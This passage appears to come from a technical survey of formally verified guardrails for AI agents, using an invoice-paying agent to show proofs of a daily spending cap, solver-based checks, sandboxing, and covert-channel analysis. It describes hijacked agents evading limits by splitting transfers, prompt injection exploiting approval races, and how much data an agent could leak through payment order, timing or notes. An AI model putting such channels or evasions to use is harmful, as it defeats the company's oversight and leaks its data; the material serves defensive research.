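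OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, used for purchases in ChatGPT, uses a separate token for each purchase. The token works once, for one merchant and one checkout session, up to a maximum amount and until a stated time. It has no field for a daily total. Ten tokens of $2,000 allow $20,000 in spending, so whoever issues the tokens has to track the daily total.

Stripe offers daily and monthly limits, and its documentation shows how much a limit in practice can differ from the exact one in a proof. Its guide for agents calls the periods "rolling", but its page on spending controls says that date-based periods start at midnight UTC, which makes them fixed calendar periods. In California in winter, the count resets at 4 p.m., so an agent with a $10,000 daily limit could spend $20,000 in one afternoon.

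Stripe adds up spending on a "best-effort basis", with a delay of up to 30 seconds. In the worst case, an agent that made a $2,000 purchase every second could spend another $60,000 before the total caught up. Tips and fees added after approval can also push spending over the limit. In Stripe's example, a merchant gets approval for $75 and then charges $92.

A business can keep its own exact count because Stripe asks it to approve or decline each purchase before the charge goes through. By default, the business has two seconds to answer before Stripe applies the card's default rules. The count enforces a limit only if those rules decline the purchase whenever the business's server fails to answer. The business also has to leave a margin for merchants that charge more than it approved.

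## Proving that the interface holds whatever the model does

The loss figures for the daily cap depend on the payment software keeping a correct total, whatever the agent asks for. Testers can try thousands of sequences of payments, but a hijacked agent may send one they didn't try. A proof can cover every sequence, provided it assumes nothing about which one the agent will choose.

### Any action in any order

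Moon and Varshney remove that assumption with havoc, a standard technique for verifying ordinary software. They use Dafny, a programming language with an automatic proof checker, and replace the call that gets the AI model's next action with a method that has a return type but no body. The only information Dafny has about the result is its type, so it accepts only proofs that hold for every value of that type.

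In the invoice example, the type might allow two kinds of action, "stop" and pay(invoice_id). The proof has to cover requests for every possible invoice number in every state the software can reach, including requests for invoices that don't exist or that the company has already paid. A parser turns the model's text into one of these actions before the verified code receives it. If the parser misreads "pay 117" as "pay 171", the agent pays the wrong invoice, but the cap still holds because the proof already covers that request.

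A more capable model can't weaken this result, because even a cleverer sequence of payments has to be built from the same set of actions. The result also holds for a model that chooses at random, since each run still produces one particular sequence. Moon and Varshney compare the idea to a reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity if active control is lost. Alignment training, by contrast, at best covers the kinds of input it was designed for.

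The result applies only to actions that go through the interface, and a more capable model may well be better at finding bugs in the software beneath it. Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let programs gain higher privileges, went undiscovered for nearly a decade until April 2026. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running a verified interface inside a sandbox.

### Linking a simple description to the real software

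The rule "no more than $10,000 a day" is easy to check against a short description of the payment software, but much harder to check against the software itself, which also has to deal with retries, database errors and badly formed records. The proof therefore uses an abstract transition system, which contains only what is needed to state the rule, and a concrete one, which follows the actual program.

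For the invoice agent, the abstract state could be a single number, the day's total. The concrete state might be a table of each order's date, amount and status, which together determine that total. Both systems accept the same actions, and each step of either system emits a boundary event, here either an order to the bank or "no effect".

The verifier first proves that the abstract system always obeys the rule. It then proves that the concrete system refines the abstract one, meaning roughly that the program never does anything the short description doesn't allow. Write *s* ~ *t* when the abstract state *s* correctly describes the concrete state *t*, and use the same sign for matching events. Refinement requires three things:

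- **Start.** The two starting states match.
- **Step.** Suppose *s* ~ *t*, and the program can respond to action *a* in state *t* by emitting event *f* and moving to state *t′*. Then the abstract system can respond to *a* in state *s* by emitting some event *e* ~ *f* and moving to some state *s′* ~ *t′*.
- **Safety.** Whenever two steps match in this way and the abstract step obeys the abstract rule, the concrete step obeys the concrete rule.

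A timeout might make the program send a $700 order twice in response to one action. The abstract system can send only one order per action, so it would have no matching step, and Dafny would reject the proof. The safety condition guards against a bad definition of "matching". If the abstract system counts in dollars and the program in cents, somebody might match an abstract order for $700 with a real order for $70,000. The real order would break the cap even though the abstract one obeyed it, so the proof would fail again.

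By the soundness theorem, if the abstract system obeys its rule for every sequence of actions, and the concrete system refines the abstract one, then the concrete system obeys its own rule at every step, whatever the AI model does.

The proof starts with any run of the program. The program and the abstract system begin in matching states. The step condition guarantees that the abstract system can match the program's first step using the same action, which leaves the two systems in matching states again. Repeating this for each later step builds an abstract run with exactly the actions the AI model chose. Every abstract run obeys the abstract rule, so this one does too, and the safety condition extends this result to the program one step at a time.

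The theorem concerns the events in the concrete system. Moon and Varshney need effect exclusivity to extend it to the agent's real effects.

### The test on PocketFlow

The argument is short. Most of the work is writing the two systems and the proof that links them, and Moon and Varshney had AI models do much of it. They chose PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines that represents a workflow as a graph of steps and uses each action to select the next step. Its interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a workspace folder, call only allowlisted tools and take at most a set number of steps.

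In a seven-phase pipeline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs. When Dafny rejected a proof, the pipeline could revise the proof but not the property being proved. Dafny then compiled the verified program to Python.

The step that wrote the safety property normally had no access to PocketFlow's code. A model that has read the code may write a property that just describes what the code does, and the program will then satisfy it even if the code has bugs. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also tried the pipeline with the code available to this step.

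The four runs covered two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. Removing the barrier raised token use by 25% to 56%, because the model also had to read the code.

These figures suggest that a company could feasibly repeat the proof whenever it changed a small interface. They provide little evidence about larger interfaces, which need more proof cases. Moon and Varshney name frameworks with dozens of action types as the next test.

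### A proof that checked nothing

A proof checker can't judge whether a specification is worth proving. The pipeline therefore put each specification through three checks before the final proof:

- **Resolution.** The specification has to parse and pass type-checking within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline removes nearly all the substance of the proof, and Dafny has to reject what remains. If Dafny accepts it, the specification demands too little.
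- **Discrimination.** An AI model plants a plausible mistake in the proof, and Dafny has to reject that too.

Every specification passed, including one whose safety rule applied to nothing. The document-retrieval agent was supposed to read only documents on an allowlist, but the specification template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. With the barrier in place, the model used the tool-call field for documents, so it proved the right rule, although the rule was labeled as one about tool calls. Without the barrier, the model detected that the workflow made no such tool calls and left the field empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the allowlist" was then true only because no tool calls were recorded, and nothing limited which documents the agent could read.

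The vacuity and discrimination checks missed this because they test the structure of the refinement proof, not whether each safety rule ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that the program can reach a state in which the field isn't empty. For the invoice agent, this means finding a run in which the day's total rises above zero. If no such run exists, the cap holds only because the modelled tool never makes a payment.

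A specification can also cover too few ways of using the software. In an example from *Pre-QED* (2026), a verifier can prove that a library's test program doesn't crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. The library still has a memory error that appears when a client reads twice from the same handle, which the test program never does. The paper proposes using the input to select any sequence of operations that the library's contract permits. A proof about a payment tool likewise needs to cover sequences of payments, since checking one payment from a total of zero wouldn't show that the second stays within the cap.

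### The trusted base

Once Dafny has accepted everything, the guarantee still depends on parts that the proof doesn't check:

- The rule itself. If someone types $100,000 instead of $10,000, Dafny will prove the wrong cap.
- The definitions of which states and events match, since they determine what the proof says about the program.
- Effect exclusivity.
- The parser and a small piece of connecting code, which have to deliver an action of the declared type, though not the action the AI model intended.
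- Dafny's proof checker and its compiler.

The list doesn't include the AI model, its training or its prompts. The theorem also doesn't cover timing, hardware or what happens when several parts of the program run at once. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled Python with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This is some evidence that the compiler worked correctly, but it doesn't prove it.

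Dafny will report a faulty refinement proof, but it won't report an effect that bypasses the interface or a rule that somebody forgot to write, so people have to look for those. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) similarly uses Lean, another proof checker, for its theorems and separately lists the assumptions needed to apply them to a deployed system.

*Proof of Execution* (2026) puts such assumptions into the guarantee as named error terms, including terms for incomplete records and inaccurate clocks. It also shows how to justify the assumption that the record of outside actions is complete. The record will be complete if only the component that performs those actions holds the credentials for them, as when only the payment software has the bank login.

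### A proof that the agent never exceeds its daily cap

The cap applies to payments that no person has approved, and it resets at midnight. Let *S* be the amount the software has actually sent today without approval, and *T* the total it has recorded. When the agent calls pay(invoice_id), the software looks up the amount *a*. If *T* + *a* is more than $10,000, it sends nothing. Otherwise it changes *T* to *T* + *a* and then sends the order. (Payments over $2,000 also need approval, but the proof doesn't use that rule.)

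The proof makes six assumptions:

- **A1.** Every unapproved payment by the agent goes through this software.
- **A2.** The software finishes checking and updating *T* for one call before it starts on another.
- **A3.** Each accepted call sends at most one order, for at most *a*, even after a crash or a retry.
- **A4.** Only accepted payments and the midnight reset change *T*, and *T* survives a restart.
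- **A5.** Amounts are never negative, and no sum is too large for the software to store.
- **A6.** Each order leaves on the date on which the software counted it.

We claim that *S* ≤ *T* ≤ $10,000 at all times. This holds at the start, when both totals are zero. We now assume it holds at some moment and consider everything that could happen next.

1. The software refuses a payment. Neither total changes.
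2. The software accepts a payment. The new recorded total, *T* + *a*, is at most $10,000 because the software has just checked it (A2, A5). The amount sent rises by at most *a* (A3), so it is now at most *S* + *a*, which is no more than *T* + *a*.
3. Midnight passes. Both totals return to zero (A6).
4. Anything else happens, such as the clerk adding a supplier. *S* doesn't change (A1), and neither does *T* (A4).

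The claim therefore still holds after any next step, and by induction after any number of steps. Since *S* never exceeds *T*, the agent never sends more than $10,000 in a day without approval.

The less obvious assumptions matter too. Without A5, the agent could use a credit note for −$5,000 to lower *T* without bringing any money back. Without A6, an order that the software counted just before midnight could go out just after midnight and not be included in the new day's total.

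The $30,000 figure for 72 hours relied on a rolling cap, which has a different proof. The software records the time of each payment. Before making another, it adds up the payments from the previous 24 hours and refuses the new one if it would bring the total above $10,000. The last payment in any 24-hour period came less than 24 hours after all the others in that period. The software therefore included them when it checked the last payment, so the total for the period is at most $10,000.

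### Assumptions that fail in real software

Agent software often breaks assumptions similar to A2 and A3. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested how six open-source agent frameworks pause, cancel and time out. Five can ask a person to approve an action before it happens. In all five, another action from the same step could go ahead while the first one waited, so a rejection could come too late. When real AI models drove unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. It was much less of a problem in more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made changes one at a time, but a prompt injection could still trigger it reliably.

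Khan also found that the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph could repeat an action when they resumed a paused run, because they restarted the interrupted step from the beginning. If the invoice agent's payment tool repeated a $700 payment this way but counted it once, *S* would be $1,400 and *T* would be $700.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve each outside action before it happens. It holds actions during a pause and recognises repeated requests. Khan verified a model of its core with several proof tools, then compared the model with the code over 12 million operations and found no difference. The comparison is strong evidence, but not proof, that the code matches the model. SoundGate adds about a millisecond to each change, and it too depends on effect exclusivity.

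The order of recording and sending also matters. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, distinguishes checking that an action fits the budget from reserving part of the budget for it. The system records the reservation before the action begins. If nobody can tell afterwards how much the action used, it counts the maximum against the budget. The invoice software likewise records *a* before it sends the payment order. A crash between the two steps then wastes some of the day's allowance, but if the software sent the payment order first, a crash could leave a payment uncounted.

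The recipient of a payment sometimes decides the final charge. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets and proves that spending on calls to AI models can be kept under a cap by reserving an upper estimate of each call's cost. The proof assumes that the estimate is never too low and that the provider bills for no more output than the caller allowed. Card payments would need a similar reserve for A3 to hold.

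### Checking each action with a solver

Other systems give up some of this generality, usually to handle richer rules or wider interfaces. Wu and colleagues check each action when it arrives, using Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. Their guardrail gives Z3 the current state, the proposed action and the safety rules, and blocks the action if the three contradict each other. An induction much like the one above then shows that the agent can't reach a state that breaks a rule.

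In one test case, an agent with privilege level 1 can transfer at most 500 a day, and changing that limit requires level 10. AI models tried to get around the limit by splitting a large transfer into small ones or by raising the limit. The guardrail blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate transfer, taking 0.44 milliseconds per decision. A language model acting as judge took about 15 seconds, and its accuracy ranged from 43% to 100% depending on which model it was judging. A simpler checker kept no running total of transfers, so it was right only half the time for four of the five models.

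Wu and colleagues present this small, staged test as an illustration of the mechanism. Their proof assumes that each structured action has exactly the effects its formula describes, that the agent can't alter the rules or the recorded state, and that every action passes through the guardrail. They also acknowledge that an agent can exploit a missing rule while complying with all the existing ones.

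A solver can allow an unsafe action because it only needs to find some values for the unknowns that satisfy the rules. Wu and colleagues avoid this in the transfer case, where the state and the action together determine the new total.

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) used the Z3 solver with an airline agent that had 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy. One automatic translation of the policy allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but never prohibited later ones, so the solver let late cancellations through.

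Even after they repaired the rules by hand, 29% of the agent's attempts to change data were invalid, down from about half without the solver. With the solver, the agent also made fewer correct changes. Errors could also enter through the facts, which a language model supplied by reading the conversation. If it got a booking date wrong, Z3 could reason correctly and still reach the wrong result.

It is safer for the solver to check whether an action could break a rule than whether it could comply. Suppose an invoice record doesn't show whether anyone approved the invoice. The payment could comply with the rules, because the invoice might have been approved, so software that checks only for possible compliance would allow it. Software that checks for possible violations would block the payment, because the approval might be missing.

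### Verified policy code

Before an agent runs, *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the code that will check the agent's actions. A language model converts a written safety request into a Python function with preconditions and postconditions. A program verifier proves that the function satisfies these conditions, and the function then checks each action the agent proposes.

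The proof shows that the code satisfies its conditions, but a language model also wrote the conditions. If the model translates "pay only approved invoices" into "pay only invoices marked as received", the function can satisfy that condition and still pay the wrong invoices. VeriGuard can prompt the user to clarify ambiguities, but when no user is available it picks the most plausible interpretation.

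A language model also fills in the function's inputs while the agent is running, so even a correct function may check an incorrect description of the action. The tool pay(invoice_id) avoids this problem by reading the facts from the company's records.

### Labels, searches and shell commands

Doshi and colleagues propose enforcing the rules from their hazard analysis by labeling every tool with what it can do, whether its data is confidential and how far to trust its output. Software could then block private data from reaching a tool that writes to external systems. If a supplier labels a tool incorrectly, the software will enforce the rules using the wrong information. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the enforcement engine when they wrote the paper.

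Their Alloy check covered only runs up to a chosen length, so it could miss violations that occur only in longer runs. Suppose an agent must not spend more than $10,000 a day, but its payment tool enforces only a $2,000 limit per payment. A search of up to five payments would find no violation, because five payments can total at most $10,000. A sixth payment could break the rule. The induction proof covers runs of any length.

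*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shell, the hardest interface to verify. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's system calls and holds its network requests. It translates these observations into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as copying a file or uploading one to a website. A policy then determines whether Tether keeps the file changes and releases the requests.

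In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report and then repeats the upload. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the identical second command because the "sensitive" label moved with the copied data. Sistla and colleagues can prove in Lean that a policy maintains a rule like this over runs of any length.

Tether's translation from system calls to abstract actions was tested on randomly generated chains of file operations, but it wasn't proved correct. The translation also errs on the side of caution. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them.

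On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked every attack whose actions it could fully trace, and stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of legitimate runs. Those results exclude attacks through databases or background programs. Tether can't follow these in detail, but it can block access to them altogether. Its trusted base is also much larger than Dafny's proof checker and some connecting code, since it includes the operating system's kernel, the software that records system calls, the disposable file system, the network proxy and the translation.

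### Bounds on the probability of a violation

Some rules depend on tools that make mistakes, such as a detector for personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on the probability that an agent has broken such a rule.

In one of the paper's examples, a file has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, and the tool that removes it fails 10% of the time. The agent combines the cleaned file with another that has a 20% chance of being sensitive, then emails the result. If these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be 27.2%. But the removal tool might fail only on sensitive files, and only when the other file is harmless. The chance of a leak would then be 10% + 20% = 30%. If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, it would block the email only if it used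 the second calculation.

Their method never underestimates this worst case if the failure rates are known, the description of what each tool does is correct, and attackers can't make the tools fail. The last assumption is doubtful for an invoice checker, because fraudsters write some of the documents it reads. In tests with agents' recorded actions, the method took about a quarter of a second on average.

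On long runs the limit can rise to 100%, which makes it useless. Suppose a tool that checks invoices made no mistakes in 1,000 trials. The statistical method that Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend would put its failure rate at no more than about 0.3% per invoice, with 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one mistake in a month of 200 invoices would be about 45% if the mistakes were independent. If nothing is known about how they are related, the limit is the sum of the individual risks, or 60%, and it reaches 100% at the 335th invoice.

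### Which approaches need an environment model

| Approach | What it proves | What it assumes | Environment model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | Every modelled effect obeys the policy, for every sequence of typed actions | The trusted base listed above | None |
| Wu and colleagues | No reachable state breaks a stated rule | Each action has the effects its formula describes, and nobody can alter the rules | How each action changes the state, which may be as little as a running total |
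| Winston and colleagues | Each permitted call is consistent with the encoded rules | The rules are complete, and a language model extracts the facts correctly | None |
| Miculicich and colleagues | The policy code meets its conditions | A language model writes the right conditions and supplies the right inputs | None |
| Doshi and colleagues | No violation in any run up to a chosen length | The labels are right | The tools and the data that moves between them |
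| Sistla and colleagues | The policy maintains its rules over runs of any length | The translation from system calls is right, along with the software beneath it | Files, privileges and network connections |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | An upper limit on the probability of a violation | The failure rates and tool descriptions are right, and attackers can't cause failures | What each tool does, with probabilities |

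The probabilistic method could also estimate the probability that an outcome property such as "no money reaches a fraudster" holds. The earlier estimate of a 3.9% chance that at least one of the 40 suppliers is fraudulent assumed that their risks were independent. Without that assumption, the chance is at most 4%, so correlations hardly matter here. The result depends far more on the one-in-a-thousand estimate for each supplier.

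## Effects that bypass the interface

The proof of the daily cap assumed that every unapproved payment goes through the payment software. A good sandbox makes this assumption plausible, but an agent that stays in its sandbox and under its cap can still have effects the proof doesn't cover. A permitted payment can carry a message to whoever sees it. Another program may act on a note the agent wrote, or another agent may have the one permission this agent lacks.

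### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Wrong results are evidence that the program did the job badly, but the customer will generally not notice if it passes the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. A company with a hijacked agent faces the same problem, because the agent handles the company's data while working for somebody else.

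A program can leak data through storage, by writing something that an unconfined program reads at once or much later. It can also encode data in its legitimate outputs, such as the amount on the bill for its services, which is Lampson's example. It can also use what he called covert channels, which nobody intended for communication, such as its effect on the machine's load. Storage and covert channels are side channels, paths by which information or influence leaves a system without using its intended outputs.

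Engineers now more often distinguish storage channels from timing channels. In a timing channel, the receiver learns from when something happens or how long it takes. *Time Protection* (2018) points out that the sender and receiver must therefore share some notion of time.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson considered this impractical, since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. Instead, he proposed confining every untrusted program that the first one calls and letting the customer determine what goes into the remaining channels. For instance, the customer would work out the bill and the program's owner could refuse the job, an arrangement Lampson compared to a purchase order. The tool pay(invoice_id) follows the same principle, because the company's records fix the payee and the amount.

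### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the standard definition of the absence of such channels, which they called noninterference. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explains it with a thought experiment in which all of user A's actions are deleted from a sequence of actions by everyone who uses the system, and the rest are run from the same starting state. If user B can never tell the difference, whatever the sequence, A doesn't interfere with B.

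Let α be the full sequence of actions and purge(α) the same sequence without A's actions. Let out(α, *b*) be the result B gets from taking action *b* after α. Noninterference requires that out(α, *b*) = out(purge(α), *b*) for every α and every *b*.

Suppose two of the company's agents share one $10,000 daily cap. One pays confidential legal bills and the other pays ordinary invoices. If the legal agent has already paid out $9,500, the software refuses a $700 invoice payment that it would otherwise have allowed. The shared cap limits losses, but it's also a storage channel between the two agents. Separate $10,000 caps would close the channel but double the amount the company could lose in a day.

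Rushby reduces the proof to conditions on single steps, much like the induction for the daily cap. The method is to define which states look the same to B, and then show that B gets the same results in any two such states, that taking the same action in both leads to states that still look the same to B, and that A's actions never change B's view.

The cap proof can't replace a proof of noninterference. It examined one run at a time, but noninterference compares two runs, so software could respect the cap in every run and still leak information. The definition of noninterference also covers only the results included in the formal model. If that model has no clock, a proof of noninterference doesn't rule out timing channels.

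*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for the programs that agents write and run. The guarantee is unconditional for programs that never "endorse" data (mark untrusted data as trusted). Both attacks that succeeded in its tests relied on an endorsement.

Noninterference can't hold between the invoice agent and suppliers, because the agent's job is to pay them. For such cases, Rushby's version of noninterference allows information to pass from one party to another only through a named component, which here is the payment software. How much that component should let through is a separate problem.

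### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that can divide a computer into partitions and allow only chosen channels between them. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, proved that its 8,830 lines of C code satisfy a version of noninterference with permitted channels. They assumed that all the software outside the kernel is malicious, works together and knows the whole system's code. Under the proof's other assumptions, no partition can pass information to another through memory, processor registers or the kernel's own data, except where the configuration permits it.

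Murray and colleagues first proved noninterference for a specification of the kernel, then carried it over to the C code by refinement. Refinement doesn't preserve noninterference in general. Suppose a specification lets the payment software send an order today or tomorrow. A program that sends it today only if a secret is "yes" satisfies the specification but reveals the secret. They therefore had to remove every free choice whose result other software could observe, which took almost half of the project's 51 person-months. An earlier proof that the code matches its specification had taken about 25 person-years.

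The work uncovered channels that surprised people who had known seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so one partition could find out whether another still held a reference. The fix was a rule that the system must be set up with a spare reference that no partition can delete.

The proof leaves out several things:

- **Timing.** Programs that share a processor's caches, its small fast memories, affect each other's speed. A partition can also overrun its time slot slightly.
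- **Hardware the kernel doesn't know about.** If engineers moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them between partitions, the proof might still go through.
- **Other configurations.** The proof assumes one processor, no devices that write directly to memory, no interrupts except the timer's, and a correct initial set-up.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* concedes that information-flow proofs "can never be absolute", because they cover only the channels in the model. According to seL4's summary of its proofs, confidentiality holds between the domains that its scheduler separates, not between arbitrary threads, and some platforms lack the proof altogether. In more than 15 years, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, but people have found small defects in every class of unverified code. That is a good reason to audit the exclusions first.

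Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes the general method for preventing timing leaks. The system must either divide each piece of hardware that affects program speed between programs or reset it before switching from one program to the next. After a reset, the system waits until a fixed moment so that the length of the reset reveals nothing. Most current processors lack some of the operations this needs. A prototype processor built with ETH Zürich supplies them, and the proof that seL4 can use them to prevent timing leaks is still in progress.

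None of this protects an agent that runs on ordinary Linux and calls an AI model on a provider's servers. Moon and Varshney compare the gaps in their proof, including side channels, to seL4's exclusion of hardware faults.

### Counting choices

Even when a channel can't be ruled out, it may still be possible to limit how much information it carries. If an observer can see at most *N* different outcomes, the agent can convey at most log₂ *N* bits, whatever code it uses.

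Suppose the invoice agent may pay any of the 40 suppliers any amount to the cent, up to $2,000. There are then 40 × 200,000 = 8 million possible payments, so each payment can carry about 23 bits (log₂ of 8 million). Over a month, 170 payments can carry about 3,900 bits, or 490 bytes.

At that rate, a one-megabyte file would take about 170 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key could leak in only 12 payments. A bound like this protects large collections of data much better than short secrets, which is another reason to keep keys and passwords away from the agent.

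The table gives the limit for each set of choices, assuming that everything else follows a fixed rule, including the time of each payment.

| What the agent may choose | Most it can convey in a month |
|---|---|
| Payee and amount of each of 170 payments | 490 bytes |
| Only the order of 170 approved invoices | 127 bytes |
| Only the order within each day, at eight invoices a day | 40 bytes |
| Only whether to refer each invoice to a person | 21 bytes |
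| Only whether to start each day's payment run | 3 bytes |

In the second row, pay(invoice_id) fixes the payee and amount, but the agent can still choose the order of payments. There are 170! ways to order 170 invoices, so the order can carry log₂(170!), or about 1,019 bits (127 bytes). If the agent also chooses when to pay, and an observer can see the second at which each payment leaves during an eight-hour day, the times alone can carry another 315 bytes a month. When ordinary software starts a run at noon every day and pays all approved invoices in numerical order, the agent can no longer choose the order or timing.

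These figures are upper limits. A supplier sees only its own payments, and the daily cap rules out some combinations.

The same arithmetic applies to incoming information. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses it to grade the answers that a quarantined model may give. A yes-or-no answer limits the influence of the untrusted text to one bit. By this measure, a number between 1 and 6,000 carries at most 12.6 bits, while the 30-character answer that Willison distrusted can carry more than 140 bits, even if it uses only lower-case letters and spaces. However, a low count doesn't guarantee a small loss, because a single bit can decide whether the company pays a $6,000 invoice.

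*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the counting rule to a server that could leak the weights of the AI model it runs. The logarithm of the number of outputs that pass a check limits how fast a thief could send out data undetected.

Information hidden in free text is harder to measure than in a typed payment, where the bits can be counted without estimation. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) gives each destination a budget of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate. Software estimates how many bits each outgoing message could hide and delays or blocks suspicious messages once the budget runs out. The limit is therefore only as reliable as these estimates. Metere doesn't try to eliminate hidden information entirely, because an agent that can choose whether to send a message can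 always convey one bit. Random delays reduce how much an agent can convey through the timing of its messages, but only a fixed schedule removes this channel.

### What the rules cost

The bits in the table measure the agent's freedom to make choices, and the company may want it to make some. An agent without choices can't withhold payment for goods that arrived broken, or pay early when a small supplier is short of cash. With one run a day at noon, an invoice approved at 12:05 on Friday has to wait until Monday.

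Letting the agent refer doubtful invoices to a person restores some of its judgement. The referrals take 21 bytes a month, and someone has to handle them.

Closing timing channels in hardware slows the system and wastes memory. Waiting for a fixed moment makes every operation take as long as the slowest case, and dividing a cache into fixed parts leaves some of it unused. Lampson expected enforcement to take a lot of resources and suggested limiting a channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage. Limiting capacity is probably enough for an agent that sees only invoices.

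### Finding the channels

A former engineer on Multics, an early operating system, recalls on the site Multicians realising that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology*, turned a similar idea into a method of review. The reviewer tabulates everything that different parties share, and marks which operations can change each item and which can reveal something about it. An item that one party can change and another can observe is a possible channel. Kemmerer offered the method for both storage and timing channels, but the lecture notes *Detecting Covert Channels* say it works only for storage channels.

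Here is a simplified version for the invoice agent. It includes two timing channels, when payments leave and how fast the records database responds. A reviewer would have to measure response times to find the database channel.

| Shared item | Who can change it | Who can observe it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee and amount | The agent, through pay(account, amount) | Suppliers and the bank | Take both from the records |
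| Order and time of payments | The agent | Suppliers and the bank | One fixed run a day |
| Unused part of a shared cap | Every agent under the cap | Every agent under the cap | Separate caps |
| Notes on invoices | The agent | Reporting software and other agents | A short list of codes |
| Speed of the records database | Everyone who queries it | Everyone who queries it | A separate copy, or an accepted limit |

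Addresses in web requests belong in the table too if the agent can browse.

### Software that acts on what the agent wrote

The notes in the fourth row can trigger actions in the company's other software. Suppose the agent may attach a note to any invoice. At the end of the month, reporting software copies the notes into a spreadsheet, which may run some of them as formulas. Another program might release a held payment when the note reads "checked". In both cases, the agent has only written text, which the interface permits.

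Permission systems for agents don't necessarily control what a recipient does with data after delivery. *Agent libOS*, for example, only checks whether the recipient may have the data. Lampson's rule is that any untrusted program called by a confined program must also be confined. This rule should therefore also apply to programs that later read the confined program's output.

The worst case is a later program that runs the agent's output as code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can always predict whether an agent with a general-purpose computer will run a dangerous program. In the proof, an agent runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe means predicting whether the first program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm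 can solve for all programs. Limits on memory and running time make the prediction possible in principle, but no efficient method is known.

If an agent can start only a few fixed programs, and somebody has proved each of them harmless, the agent has no dangerous program to run. Franco and Gershenson's conclusion that lists of permitted tools are also imperfect therefore goes too far for an interface this narrow. Their theorem is still a strong reason to keep agent-written text away from anything that executes it.

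To find the software that acts on an agent's output, a reviewer can proceed as follows:

1. List everything the agent can write, including file names, log entries and the text of failed requests.
2. For each item, list every program and agent with permission to read it, even if nobody expects them to. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls such a pair a "meeting", and treats any direct link between two agents as working in both directions, because a reply can also carry instructions.
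3. Find out whether each reader displays the item, bases a decision on it or executes it. People who read it need a review of their own.
4. Where a reader decides or executes, replace free text with a fixed list of values, or put the reader under the same restrictions as the agent.
5. Repeat the steps for whatever those readers write, until no new readers appear.
6. Put a harmless, distinctive word in each field of a test system, run a full month's processing and search for where the word turns up.

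Parisel scores each meeting by how far apart the two agents' permissions lie in the organisation and how sensitive those permissions are, then ignores scores below a chosen threshold. In Parisel's own example, the threshold excludes a real link through which one agent sends release decisions to another. A company with only a few agents can check every meeting instead.

### Permissions that combine

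Suppose the company has three agents. The first adds suppliers to the list after reading their applications. The second enters invoices from listed suppliers, and its entries count as approved. The third can call pay(invoice_id).

The first two agents together can't move money. The first and third can list a fraudster but have no invoice to pay. The second and third can pay only suppliers who were already on the list. With all three, a fraudster can apply with forged documents, send an invoice and get paid. The agents don't have to conspire, since the second and third only carry out their assigned tasks.

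An agent has replaced the clerk who phoned each new supplier. The proof that every payment matches an approved record still holds, but the argument that no fraudster gets paid relied on that clerk.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. This happens when the capability requires several others at once. Spera found such joint requirements in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks. Most are presumably harmless, as when booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check, but the figure suggests that reviewers can't assume such combinations are rare.

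Checking components separately misses most combinations, even for a single agent. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes this point about skills, which are sets of capabilities that someone can add to an agent. If two skills have two capabilities each, and the agent uses each capability at most once, each skill alone allows four sequences. Together they allow 64, so a reviewer who checks the skills separately misses 56 of them.

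Spera's remedy is to compute the closure of all the permissions, which means everything that they make possible together. For the three agents, the review would go like this:

1. Write down the forbidden result, "money reaches an account that a fraudster chose".
2. List the permissions of every agent that touches the same records, including agents that other departments run.
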